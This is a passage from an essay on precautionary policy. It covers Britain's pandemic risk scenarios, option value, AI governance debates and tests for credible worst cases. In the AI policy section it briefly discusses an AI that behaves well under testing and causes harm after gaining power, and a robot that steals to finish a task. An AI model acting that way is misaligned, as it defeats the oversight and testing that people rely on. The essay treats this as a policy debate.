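| 4 | 5 to 25 per cent | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25 per cent | Catastrophic |

The likelihood covers the next two years for malicious acts and the next five for everything else. The impact score reflects harm to people, essential services, the economy, security and other things the country depends on.

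On the present scale, a pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact. In 2018 a senior health official told the incoming health secretary, Matt Hancock, that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. An annual chance of 3 per cent is about 14 per cent over five years. An expert who put the five-year chance at 6 per cent and another who put it at 24 per cent would give the same likelihood score, so officials would not have to decide between them.

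### The influenza plan and COVID-19

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry Hallett chairs, examined how this system had prepared the country for COVID-19. Before 2020, the system contained two scenarios for infectious disease in people.

| Year | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: people ill | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
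|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Planners could therefore use the assessments to prepare for a huge outbreak of influenza or a small outbreak of another disease, but not for a huge outbreak of any disease except influenza. Hallett calls this a "fundamental error" by the health department and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that ran the process.

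The small outbreak scenario was based on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. In 2013 an expert committee had told the government that another new disease was likely, but declined to estimate its probability or impact any further. The planning figures alone did not show how little the experts claimed to know. In its 2016 assessment, the Cabinet Office had high confidence in the influenza scenario and low confidence in the new-disease scenario, but still judged that a new disease was unlikely to spread widely in Britain.

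The selection rules may have made the gap worse. The 2019 guidance let officials leave out a scenario if its impact resembled that of a more likely one. This saves work when the same preparations suit both, but two diseases that kill similar numbers of people can need different responses. Mass testing and contact tracing may contain a disease that spreads slowly enough, while officials planning for fast-spreading influenza may reasonably put more effort into treating the sick. Britain had no system for tracing contacts on the scale that COVID-19 required.

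The UK's plan failed mainly because it was for a different kind of emergency, so a more severe scenario would not have fixed it. The influenza scenario had already assumed 820,000 deaths. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, according to the government, even with lockdowns and vaccines.

Officials also misunderstood what the figures were for. The influenza scenario described a pandemic in which countermeasures did not work, which is sensible for deciding how much mortuary space might be needed. But Hallett found that planners treated the deaths as inevitable and gave little thought to preventing them. Hancock called this a failure of "doctrine". England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, partly agreed, but thought the country also needed a plan for when everything else had failed. Plans for preventing deaths and for coping with them are both useful, but a single scenario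 without countermeasures leads people to plan only for coping.

The public can make the opposite mistake and take a planning figure as a forecast. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the government announced a reasonable worst case of 65,000 deaths, and newspapers reported it as a prediction. The pandemic killed 457 people in the UK. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response in 2010, was uneasy about such scenarios for this reason. A few such false alarms could make people less willing to believe the next warning, even if officials never meant to predict anything.

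The assessments also left out harm from the response itself. Officials mostly scored emergencies one at a time and had not assessed the risks of a lockdown. In 2022 a government pandemic board called this a significant gap, noting that lockdown contributed to a 25 per cent fall in economic output between February and April 2020.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that it could not plan for everything and lacked the capacity for several pandemic scenarios. Her approach was to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. Other witnesses called COVID-19 a "black swan", an event nobody could reasonably have foreseen. But Hallett seems right that a larger outbreak was foreseeable, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that dangerous new coronaviruses could infect people. Hindsight makes the missing scenario look more obvious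 than it was, but adding one scenario would have been a modest demand on a system that covered risks from floods to terrorism.

### What the government changed

The 2022 assessment replaced pandemic influenza with a generic pandemic. In the version that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released, half the population falls ill, and of those, 4 per cent need hospital care and 2.5 per cent die. For a population of about 67 million, that means 1.34 million people in hospital and 840,000 deaths. The entry mentions variations, such as a new coronavirus or a sexually transmitted disease, but still has one set of figures.

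Planning has broadened more than the scenario has. *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), part of the UK government's pandemic strategy, commits all four nations to preparing for diseases that spread through the air, by mouth, by touch, through blood or sex, and through carriers such as mosquitoes. Exercise Pegasus, a national rehearsal in autumn 2025, deliberately used a disease unlike those in previous pandemics. In June 2026 the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) published its own assessment with separate worst cases for many hazards, and stressed that they were not predictions.

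The latest register, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), was published on 14 July 2026 and still gives each of its 95 risks a single reasonable worst case. In an online entry in the register, the Cabinet Office describes a "respiratory pandemic with an unassumed transmission route", which is confusing because a respiratory disease already has a route. The government says it is reviewing the method to consider multiple scenarios, according to a progress report published the same day, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The changes will begin in 2027, six years after the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended them.

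Defence Online (2026) counts seven new risks in the register, including a cyber attack on water supplies, a widespread failure of digital systems and interference in democracy. None of the seven is an AI system escaping human control. The guide to the register treats AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term problem rather than a sudden emergency, and the government assesses such risks separately. The government does recognise that AI can make cyber attacks faster and easier, and departments must show how AI could worsen the emergencies on the list.

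A member of parliament asked in February whether the next edition would include loss of control over AI. The security minister, Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered that such scenarios were in a separate AI risk register kept by the technology department, but did not promise to add them to the national one. The distinction matters because a chronic risk does not get a worst-case scenario that hospitals, power companies and local emergency services can plan around.

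In October the British government announced that it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such incidents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually handle. This description fits a sudden emergency much better than a chronic risk.

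### Several scenarios instead of one

The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the national assessment in 2021, recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk. Hallett agreed, and thought some of them should go beyond the reasonable worst case. If planners compare three or four pandemic scenarios, they are less likely to mistake any one of them for a forecast. They can also see which preparations help in all of them, such as spare hospital capacity, and which help in only one.

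The choice of scenarios matters more than the number. Planning for mild, moderate and severe influenza would have left Britain with the same gap in 2020. Scenarios are more useful when they call for different preparations, such as one disease that contact tracing could stop and another that it could not. At Fukushima, a second scenario in which water reached the generators would have raised the question of how to cool the reactors without them, whatever height of wave the company thought likely.

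The academy also advised the government to give likelihood less weight when setting priorities, because it is hard to estimate. Hallett accepted this too, since an unlikely event can still do enormous damage. But planners still need to consider likelihood. Without it, they would have no reason to spend more on floods than on a far rarer disaster of the same size, and no basis for deciding when to stop adding scenarios.

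Writing and rehearsing more scenarios takes more work, as Hammond said. The government already limits this work by planning for consequences that many emergencies share, such as a loss of power or a shortage of hospital beds. It has also started to use several scenarios outside emergency planning. The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that officials now have five scenarios for AI in 2030, from a "slow burn" to a "take-off", that departments can test their policies against.

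Several scenarios can still share a mistaken assumption if the same people write them all, or if each department includes only what it knows how to handle. Outsiders can help by challenging these assumptions. In 2026 the UK government set up a team to look for weaknesses in its own assessment of 23 emergency capabilities. It is also developing a pilot with the academy to consider what the country can do across a broader range of scenarios. A group of academics and industry experts is planned to advise on the pilot's method (UK government, 2025).

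## Learning by trial, building resilience and keeping options open

Planners can easily prepare for the wrong disaster, as Britain's influenza plans showed. Some critics of precaution think societies should put less effort into predicting dangers and more into discovering them on a small scale, recovering from mistakes and staying able to change course.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known argument of this kind in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasts anticipation (preventing predicted dangers) with resilience (learning from errors how to recover and do better). He accepts that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but thinks resilience usually works better.

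One reason is that nobody knows in advance which dangers are real. If many people try new things on a small scale, some of them get hurt, but everyone learns where the hazards are. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, stresses that centralized safety rules block this process. Suppose there are 100 possible hazards, of which three are real. Preventing each one costs $1 million, and each real hazard does $10 million of damage before people notice and fix it. Preventing them all costs $100 million, while waiting for the real ones to appear costs $30 million. But if one of the three would do more than $80 million of damage, preventing all 100 is cheaper.

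According to a profile by Contemporary Thinkers, Wildavsky also warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use might lead people to replace it with one they know much less about.

Wildavsky's third argument is that wealth protects people. In *Richer is Safer* (1981), he cites British data in which people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. A safety rule that makes society poorer may therefore cause deaths elsewhere. If every $50 million of lost income led to one extra death, a rule costing $1 billion would have to save more than 20 lives to be worthwhile. The true figure can't be derived from the British data, because illness also makes people poor, and some of the safety of rich countries comes from preventive measures such as clean water. The argument is strongest against expensive rules with small benefits and gives little reason to reject cheap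 ones.

### The innovation principle

Since 2013 a group of industrial companies in the European Union has promoted an "innovation principle" to complement the precautionary principle. Its weak form requires lawmakers to assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. In 2019 the American think tank ITIF recommended a stronger form for AI, arguing that most innovations benefit society and pose only modest risks, so governments should encourage them, add safeguards where necessary and not let speculative concerns hold them back. The policy writer Adam Thierer would allow new technologies by default unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, which reverses the burden of proof in the Wingspread statement.

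Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, proves that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. The proof uses a model of a regulator with imperfect evidence. The evidence is a score that tends to be higher for harmful innovations, and the regulator restricts any innovation that scores above a cut-off. Errors cost least, on average, when the cut-off is the score at which

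P(score if harmful) / P(score if harmless) = [P(harmless) × cost of a false alarm] / [P(harmful) × cost of a missed warning].

If missed warnings are much worse than false alarms, the cut-off is so low that almost any score leads to a restriction. The regulator then has no reason to wait for more evidence, which is how Kaivanto interprets the Rio principle. If false alarms are much worse, the regulator should allow the innovation at once, in line with the weak innovation principle. Between these extremes, the regulator should wait and monitor. The two principles therefore follow from one rule that accounts for both kinds of error.

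How strict a regulator should be also depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose an innovation is as likely to be harmful as harmless, and missing a harmful one is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If harmful innovations score only one standard deviation higher on average on a test for harm, the best cut-off clears about one harmless innovation in 50,000, so testing is nearly pointless. If they score three standard deviations higher, the best cut-off clears about half of the harmless innovations and only about one in 800 of the harmful ones. People who think the evidence is worthless will want to approve everything or block everything as soon as they think one kind of error is slightly worse. Kaivanto suggests that this is how distrust of science polarizes people.

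The proof depends on defining the weak principles as requirements to count costs. The strong forms still conflict, because their supporters believe that safety or innovation must not be traded away. Kaivanto acknowledges that even people who accept the weak forms can disagree about every number in the formula.

Regulators can apply the model through a sandbox, in which a company tests a product for a limited time under supervision. Britain's medicines regulator opened one for medical AI in 2024. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes do not suit general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their uses and so nobody can estimate how bad each error would be.

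### What waiting is worth

A decision-maker can allow an activity, ban it, or wait for better information. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value". Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in 1974 for the development of wilderness, which people can put off but cannot undo.

Suppose an activity yields 10 in each of two periods if it is safe, but a total of −100 if the hazard is real, which has probability p. Proceeding now has an expected value of 20(1 − p) − 100p, or 20 − 120p, which is better than never proceeding if p is below 16.7 per cent. Now suppose that the decision-maker can learn whether the hazard is real by waiting one period. They then proceed only if the activity is safe, and gain 10 in the remaining period, so waiting has an expected value of 10(1 − p). This is higher than the expected value of proceeding now if p is above 9.1 per cent.

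| Probability that the hazard is real | Proceed now | Wait and learn the truth | Wait and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 14.0 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 12 per cent | 5.6 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 40 per cent | −28.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

If the risk is 12 per cent, proceeding is worth the gamble, but waiting is better. Waiting can also settle a disagreement between experts about what to do. An expert who puts the risk at 12 per cent would rather proceed than ban the activity, and one who puts it at 40 per cent would rather ban it, but both should prefer to wait.

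Waiting has this advantage only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. Otherwise, it only gives up the first period's gain. Proceeding now is then better than waiting at any risk below 16.7 per cent, and above that it is best never to proceed. Partial information may not be enough either. With these payoffs, if a study never raises a false alarm but misses some real hazards, waiting for it is not the best choice at any level of risk unless it would detect more than half of the real hazards. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore say what people will learn during it, and how.

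### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar ideas to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organizations take time to adopt new tools. They also reject expected-value calculations about an AI catastrophe, because forecasters have nothing comparable to an insurer's accident records or a poker player's knowledge of the deck, and the forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

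Since they doubt that experts will ever agree, they recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, whichever side is right. These include early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reporting and more research on risks. They also cautiously support promoting competition and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they want governments to be ready to change course.

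They oppose nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or a ban on open-weight models. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and falling costs make limits harder to enforce. If many services rely on a few companies' models, one flaw could also affect them all, as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also think a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

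The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that if open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, restrictions give governments only months, which they should use to strengthen defences. Governments could help hospitals, schools and power companies use AI to find their own security flaws, and could require firms that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Such screening also works against terrorists who do not use AI.

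Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society can adapt, noting that automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws for years and that defenders came to rely on them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people still mostly had to turn those flaws into attacks themselves, whereas AI agents can now do much of that work. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the change to be smooth, and they concede that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking that resilience requires. This is a serious weakness, because defences cannot protect a hospital if nobody pays for them.

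### Building the capacity to regulate

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI start from the opposite expectation about AI. They think there is a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knows what form the change will take, but they think governments will eventually have to regulate AI and will need years to prepare. They therefore want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well later.

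Their proposals include:

- requiring companies to report safety information to the government, alongside transparency laws like those in California and New York;
- protecting employees who report serious dangers, even when no law has been broken;
- paying for more government testing of AI models, and for a reserve of outside experts who can advise in an emergency;
- setting security standards to prevent the theft of models;
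- writing conditional rules that take effect only when a stated event occurs.

Winter and Bullock prefer this to detailed regulation because lawmakers have often predicted technology badly. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. An agency could have updated the bill's definition much faster than the legislature.

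They would limit the burden on companies but spend almost without limit on government capacity, arguing that even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost. This goes too far, because high stakes alone do not justify every expense. In Jones's model of spending on AI safety, the best amount fell to zero when the money did little to reduce the risk. But most of the measures they list are cheap, so the case for them doesn't depend on the 5 per cent argument.

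### Errors that cannot be undone

People can learn from an error only if they survive it, and Wildavsky early on made an exception to learning by trial and error for cases where they would not. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) write in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. A year later, in *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident at Three Mile Island refuted his views, arguing that accidents show that risk is part of life. The nuclear industry could learn from that accident because the damage was limited.

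The option-value example shows how much it matters whether a small trial can cause the whole loss. Suppose people learn nothing by waiting, but can run the activity at a tenth of its full scale in the first period. This trial gains 1 or loses 10, and reveals whether the hazard is real. If the activity is safe, they proceed in full in the second period. The plan is worth 11(1 − p) − 10p, or 11 − 21p, and is the best choice for any risk p between about 9 and 52 per cent. But if even a small trial would trigger the whole loss of 100, the plan is worth 11 − 111p and is never the best choice. People should then proceed in full if they can accept the risk, and otherwise not start.

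A central dispute is whether advanced AI is like this. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system would have to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips quickly and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that an AI system might behave well during testing and cause harm only after gaining power. But they regard such deception as an engineering problem. In their view, developers can tackle it by examining the system's internal workings, and other safeguards would help to contain it.

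They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI systems pursue harmful goals of their own, a "speculative" risk, because further research might show that the true risk is zero. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project object that setting such risks aside treats uncertainty as if it were safety. In early March 2020, some people thought a severe COVID-19 pandemic was unlikely because the case for one rested on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread in other countries as it had in Wuhan. By the time these were proven, it was too late to prepare. The forecasters add that defensive AI doesn't help if the defenders' own systems are misaligned.

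This is a strong objection to ignoring speculative risks, but a weaker one to the policies Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, many of which the AI Futures Project also supports. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply about testing is less convincing. It works if a system's failures in minor tasks resemble the failures that matter, but a deceptive system is dangerous because its failures in minor tasks might not.

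Winter and Bullock accept in theory that a possible infinite loss can outweigh any finite benefit, but they doubt that this justifies restricting AI, let alone halting it. They argue that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue the research, and that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. The argument about authoritarian states is weaker against an agreement that included them, though Winter and Bullock consider a treaty banning frontier AI unrealistic in the near future.

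Their own strategy works only if a warning arrives in time for governments to act on it. A reader commenting on a shorter version by Bullock (2026) observed that the harder problem is deciding when to use the powers governments have built up. Conditional rules help, because officials can agree on the trigger before companies and voters have a stake in a particular case. But a rule triggered by proof of serious harm will come too late to prevent an irreversible error, so officials would have to act on evidence that some experts still dispute.

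## How to tell whether a worst case is credible

A rule that allows action on unproven warnings has to exclude disasters that people have merely imagined. The philosopher Neil Manson showed why in 2002 when he criticized what he called the catastrophe principle, the idea that the bare possibility of a catastrophe justifies precaution. Under this principle, governments must cut fossil fuel use because burning fossil fuels might make the Earth uninhabitable. But someone can also imagine the cuts causing an economic collapse, then a nuclear war, then human extinction, so the principle also requires governments not to make them.

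*The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) compares this with a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics answered that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to protect themselves.

Manson's objection no longer holds if a rule requires some evidence for each scenario, unless the evidence for both disasters is equally good. But Turner and Hartzell warn against requiring too much, because the more evidence a rule requires, the less it applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for.

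Gardiner's conditions for maximin appear to require calling a threat realistic without knowing its probability, which may also seem impossible. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, answers that probabilities in such cases are unclear rather than absent. Any evidence that makes a threat realistic also supports at least a rough estimate of its probability.

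### Five tests and two scenarios

Hopster's example of a contested scenario is the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could eventually raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres and would probably be irreversible once it passed a tipping point. Scientists take it seriously but cannot say exactly where that point lies or how fast the ice would melt. Hopster's example of a fanciful scenario is that 5G phone networks will do enormous damage to people's health.

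One way to separate credible worst cases from the rest is to set a probability cut-off. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, trace this idea to the US Food and Drug Administration, which argued in the 1980s that it should ignore substances that were extremely unlikely to cause cancer in the amounts people consumed. For some food additives, the lifetime risk was 1 in 19 billion. Officials don't need an exact figure, as long as experts agree that the risk is below the cut-off.

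Ice-sheet collapse would pass almost any cut-off if its probability were between 1 and 18 per cent, a range Hopster invents for illustration. A cut-off is less helpful with 5G, because there is no record of similar disasters to estimate a probability from. An official who finds the danger absurd might say one in a billion and a campaigner might say one in ten, so each would use the cut-off to confirm what they already believed.

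Henry Shue proposes taking a threat seriously, even without a numerical probability, if people understand the mechanism that would cause the harm and the conditions for it are emerging. The loss of West Antarctic ice meets both criteria. Much of the ice rests on rock that lies below sea level and slopes downwards inland. As warm seawater melts the edge, the ice retreats to deeper ground, where it is thicker and flows out faster, so the retreat can sustain itself. Warm water already reaches some of the glaciers. By contrast, 5G lacks an understood mechanism for catastrophic harm. Its radio waves carry too little energy to break chemical bonds, and their established effect on the body is slight warming, which safety limits keep small.

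Shue's test works well here, but it would have failed with asbestos. Doctors saw that asbestos workers were falling ill long before anyone could explain how the fibres caused cancer. A regulator should therefore accept a suspicious pattern of harm as an alternative to a known mechanism.

The philosopher David Resnik proposes a broader test. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he requires scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, which may draw on its coherence, explanatory power, precedents, analogies, precision or simplicity. Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability, so a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost certainly won't happen. The ice-sheet scenario fits known physics and explains why some glaciers are retreating. There is no unexplained epidemic that the 5G scenario would explain, and earlier phone networks offer no precedent for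 a health disaster. But Resnik's criteria can conflict, and he gives no formula for weighing them, so experts may still disagree about whether a threat is plausible.

Gregor Betz, a philosopher of science, proposes a much weaker test. He counts a scenario as a serious possibility if it is consistent with everything people already know. A collapse of the ice sheet seems to pass, though a computer model that predicts one would not be enough to show that it passes. Climate models rely on simplifications that scientists know to be false, so their results might also conflict with what is known. The 5G scenario might pass too, because existing knowledge makes a health disaster very unlikely without strictly ruling it out.

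Under Betz's test, the less people know about a subject, the more disasters count as possible. He tends to accept this, and would tell policymakers which possibilities scientists have confirmed and which someone has merely suggested. The test is useful for listing things to investigate, but too permissive for deciding what to ban. *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* adds that flaws in the models don't justify abandoning probabilities, and at most call for comparing the possibilist and probabilistic approaches case by case.

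Sven Ove Hansson's check addresses Manson's problem by looking for an equally good story that supports the opposite conclusion. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, accepts some arguments from mere possibility. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and is about to fire it at their own head for fun, it is reasonable to warn them that it could be loaded, even with no reason to think it is. The warning passes the check because nobody can tell a comparable story about the danger of putting the pistol down.

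To check a worst case, Hansson first asks whether the activity that might cause it could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For example, critics of nanotechnology feared that armies would use insect-sized flying robots as weapons, but such robots might also gather intelligence that helps prevent wars. He then asks whether a similar harm is just as plausible without the activity. Some people feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but almost any useful new technology could do that, so this is no reason to oppose nanotechnology in particular.

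The 5G scenario fails on both counts. Better networks might save lives by connecting ambulances to hospitals, and people could tell the same frightening story about older networks or Wi-Fi. Whether the ice-sheet scenario passes depends on which precaution is being considered. Warming may bring more snow to Antarctica, which would slightly lower the sea, but nobody has comparable evidence that this would make up for a collapse. The search for other causes is more of a problem, because an ice sheet that is already unstable may collapse even if governments cut emissions. In that case, the collapse would still be credible and a good reason to build sea walls, but a weaker reason to cut emissions.

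### Doubts about the estimate

Experts may also doubt the models behind their own estimates. Carter and Peterson imagine a substance with an estimated one-in-a-billion chance of giving a person cancer, and suppose that this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. If a regulator multiplies the two figures, the calculated risk falls to one in 100 billion. The less the regulator trusts the estimate, the smaller the danger appears. Carter and Peterson think this is clearly wrong, because the true risk could be much higher than an unreliable estimate suggests.

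Keeping the two figures separate leads to a different problem. Suppose a regulator ignores a risk only if the estimate is below one in a billion and confidence in it is at least 95 per cent. The regulator would ignore a risk of 0.9 in a billion estimated with 95.1 per cent confidence, but not a risk 900 times smaller (1 in a trillion) if confidence in that estimate were only 94.9 per cent.

Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, suggests instead calculating the probability that the substance is safe. Multiplying 0.01 by the estimated chance of safety gives just under 1 per cent, so doubt now makes the substance seem less safe. He defends this by noting that many precautionary rules require the proponent of an activity to prove its safety. Carter and Peterson reply that the burden of proof determines who must provide the evidence, not how to combine it.

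Both calculations leave out how likely the harm is if the estimate is wrong. Let c be the probability that the estimate is right, p the estimated risk, and q the risk if the estimate is wrong. The overall risk is then

c × p + (1 − c) × q.

Multiplying the two original figures assumes that q is zero, so there is no danger if the estimate is mistaken. Steglich-Petersen's calculation assumes that q is 1, so harm is certain if the estimate is mistaken. If q is 1 in 1,000, the overall risk in the cancer example is also about 1 in 1,000, a million times the original estimate. Doubt about the estimate increases the overall risk if q is greater than p and reduces it if q is smaller.

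Steglich-Petersen gives a related example of someone in Baltimore who reads that there is an 80 per cent chance of thunderstorms, then realises that the forecast may have been for Chicago. The doubt alone does not show whether the risk in Baltimore is higher or lower than 80 per cent. Carter and Peterson accept this, but assume that most publicly debated risks are too large to ignore, so doubt about a reassuring estimate should usually increase concern. The 5G scare was also publicly debated, which suggests that publicity is a poor guide to q.

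### Hopster's answer

Hopster defends multiplying the two probabilities, provided that the outcome is fixed and is the worst realistic one. His example is the North Sea, which scientists' models suggested would rise by at most about 1 metre this century. Allowing for doubts about the models, a planner might widen the worst case to between 1 and 2 metres and treat anything higher as far-fetched. Hopster thinks Carter and Peterson's worry applies only before the planner has widened the range. Once the worst case is fixed, weaker evidence for it makes it less credible.

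Suppose the only evidence for a 2-metre rise in sea level is an alarming study that gives it a 4 per cent probability, and that such a rise is impossible if the study is wrong. The formula then reduces to 4 per cent multiplied by the planner's confidence in the study. But suppose there is also a reassuring model in which the sea never rises by more than 2 metres. If that model is wrong because it omits some way in which ice breaks up, there might be a 5 per cent chance of a larger rise.

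| Confidence in the study or model | Chance of a 2-metre rise, based on the alarming study | Chance of more than 2 metres, which the reassuring model rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 3.6 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 2.0 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.4 per cent | 4.5 per cent |

If the plausibility threshold is 1 per cent, a planner with 90 per cent confidence in both the alarming study and the reassuring model would prepare for a rise of 2 metres but no higher. If confidence in the study fell to 10 per cent, the planner could ignore the 2-metre rise, as Hopster says. But if confidence in the model fell to 50 per cent, the planner should start preparing for more than 2 metres, as Carter and Peterson expected.

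Hopster could reply that a rise of more than 2 metres would then be realistic, so the planner should have included it before fixing the worst case. That reply is consistent, but it requires the planner to know how far the models could be wrong before using Hopster's method. His answer explains how to treat weak evidence for a disaster that someone has described, but it helps little with outcomes that the models leave out. Physicists who try to rule out doomsday accidents face a similar difficulty, since their safety arguments may contain errors.

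The choice of range also matters because Hopster would focus on its upper end. If scientists consider any probability of catastrophe from 0.001 to 10 per cent realistic, he would treat 10 per cent as the worst case. A single pessimistic study could then determine the decision, as with maxmin expected utility.

### Whether greater harm lowers the bar

Many supporters of precaution think we should require less evidence for worse disasters. Carter and Peterson illustrate this with an experimental nuclear reactor that might melt down and kill either ten people or ten billion. It would be strange to demand equally strong evidence in both cases.

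But if the evidence required can fall without limit as the feared harm grows, a large enough disaster needs almost no evidence, and the problem of tiny probabilities of enormous losses returns. Hopster therefore requires a minimum amount of evidence for any disaster, however terrible. Greater harm can lower the requirement only as far as this minimum, so the scale of the feared damage from 5G cannot make up for the lack of evidence.

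Any fixed minimum probability creates a sudden jump in policy. With a minimum of one in a million, officials would act on a 1.1-in-a-million chance that all eight billion people die, an expected loss of 8,800 lives, but ignore a 0.9-in-a-million chance, an expected loss of 7,200. Hopster replies that the boundary may be vague and contested, but that there are clear cases on each side. This is reasonable for a rule of thumb, though it doesn't remove the conflict Stefánsson identified between such thresholds and standard decision theory.

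Carter and Peterson also point out that people disagree about how bad a harm would be, so if the amount of evidence needed depends on the harm, someone has to decide whose view counts. In 2012 a $15 million highway project in Texas stopped for several weeks after someone found a spider thought to be extinct. Environmentalists and construction workers had very different views of how much its loss would matter. Accepting the view of anyone who considers the harm severe would set the standard far too low. Carter and Peterson think averaging all views would also fail, because developers and environmentalists would each take much the same position however large the real damage was.

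Steglich-Petersen answers that every rule that compares costs and benefits has this problem, and that societies already settle such conflicts through politics. His answer is persuasive for the worst catastrophes, because very few people would say that ten billion deaths are no worse than ten, even if they disagree about the value of a spider.

### Cases close to the line

Even if everyone agrees on a threshold, they may not know which side of it a scenario falls on. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, makes this objection to precautionary rules for AI systems that might be able to suffer. The philosopher Jonathan Birch would protect any being if the chance that it is sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences, is "irresponsible to ignore". But researchers disagree about what would count as evidence of consciousness in a machine, so any estimate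 of that chance has a wide margin of error. If the margin includes the threshold, nobody can apply the rule with confidence.

Banning every system whose consciousness is uncertain would not avoid the problem, because people would disagree about which systems the ban covered. Some are confident that current language models are not conscious, while others think the question is open.

The objection is most serious when crossing the threshold triggers a drastic measure. If the measures become stronger gradually as the evidence improves, a mistake near the threshold matters less. The rules McClelland discusses already require only relatively cheap precautions. Hopster suggests matching the precaution to the reason for the uncertainty. If scientists have only preliminary data, more research may be the best precaution. If the system is inherently hard to predict, research is unlikely to help soon,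 and the money may do more good elsewhere.

McClelland's own solution is to ask whether an AI system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Researchers might be able to answer this even if they cannot tell whether the system is conscious. A system with no such states cannot suffer, even if it is conscious.

Planners can do something similar with the ice sheet. People who disagree about whether the probability of collapse is above 1 per cent can still measure how fast the glaciers are retreating, and agree in advance to start raising sea walls when the retreat reaches a certain rate. This works if building the walls takes less time than the sea takes to rise. It is less suitable for deciding when to cut emissions, because the ice sheet could pass its tipping point before the retreat reached the agreed rate.

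## How scientists have judged alleged doomsday risks

Scientists have occasionally had to decide whether their own experiments could destroy life on Earth. Physicists faced this question with the atomic bomb and particle colliders, and biologists now face it with mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. In each case they could describe how the disaster would happen, which satisfies one of the usual tests of plausibility, but they had no record of similar disasters from which to estimate a probability.

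### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, three years before the first atomic bomb test, the physicist Edward Teller warned that such a bomb might burn up the planet. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), he feared that the heat would make hydrogen nuclei in the air and water fuse into helium, which would release more heat and spread the reaction until it consumed the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, as saying he would rather accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending humanity.

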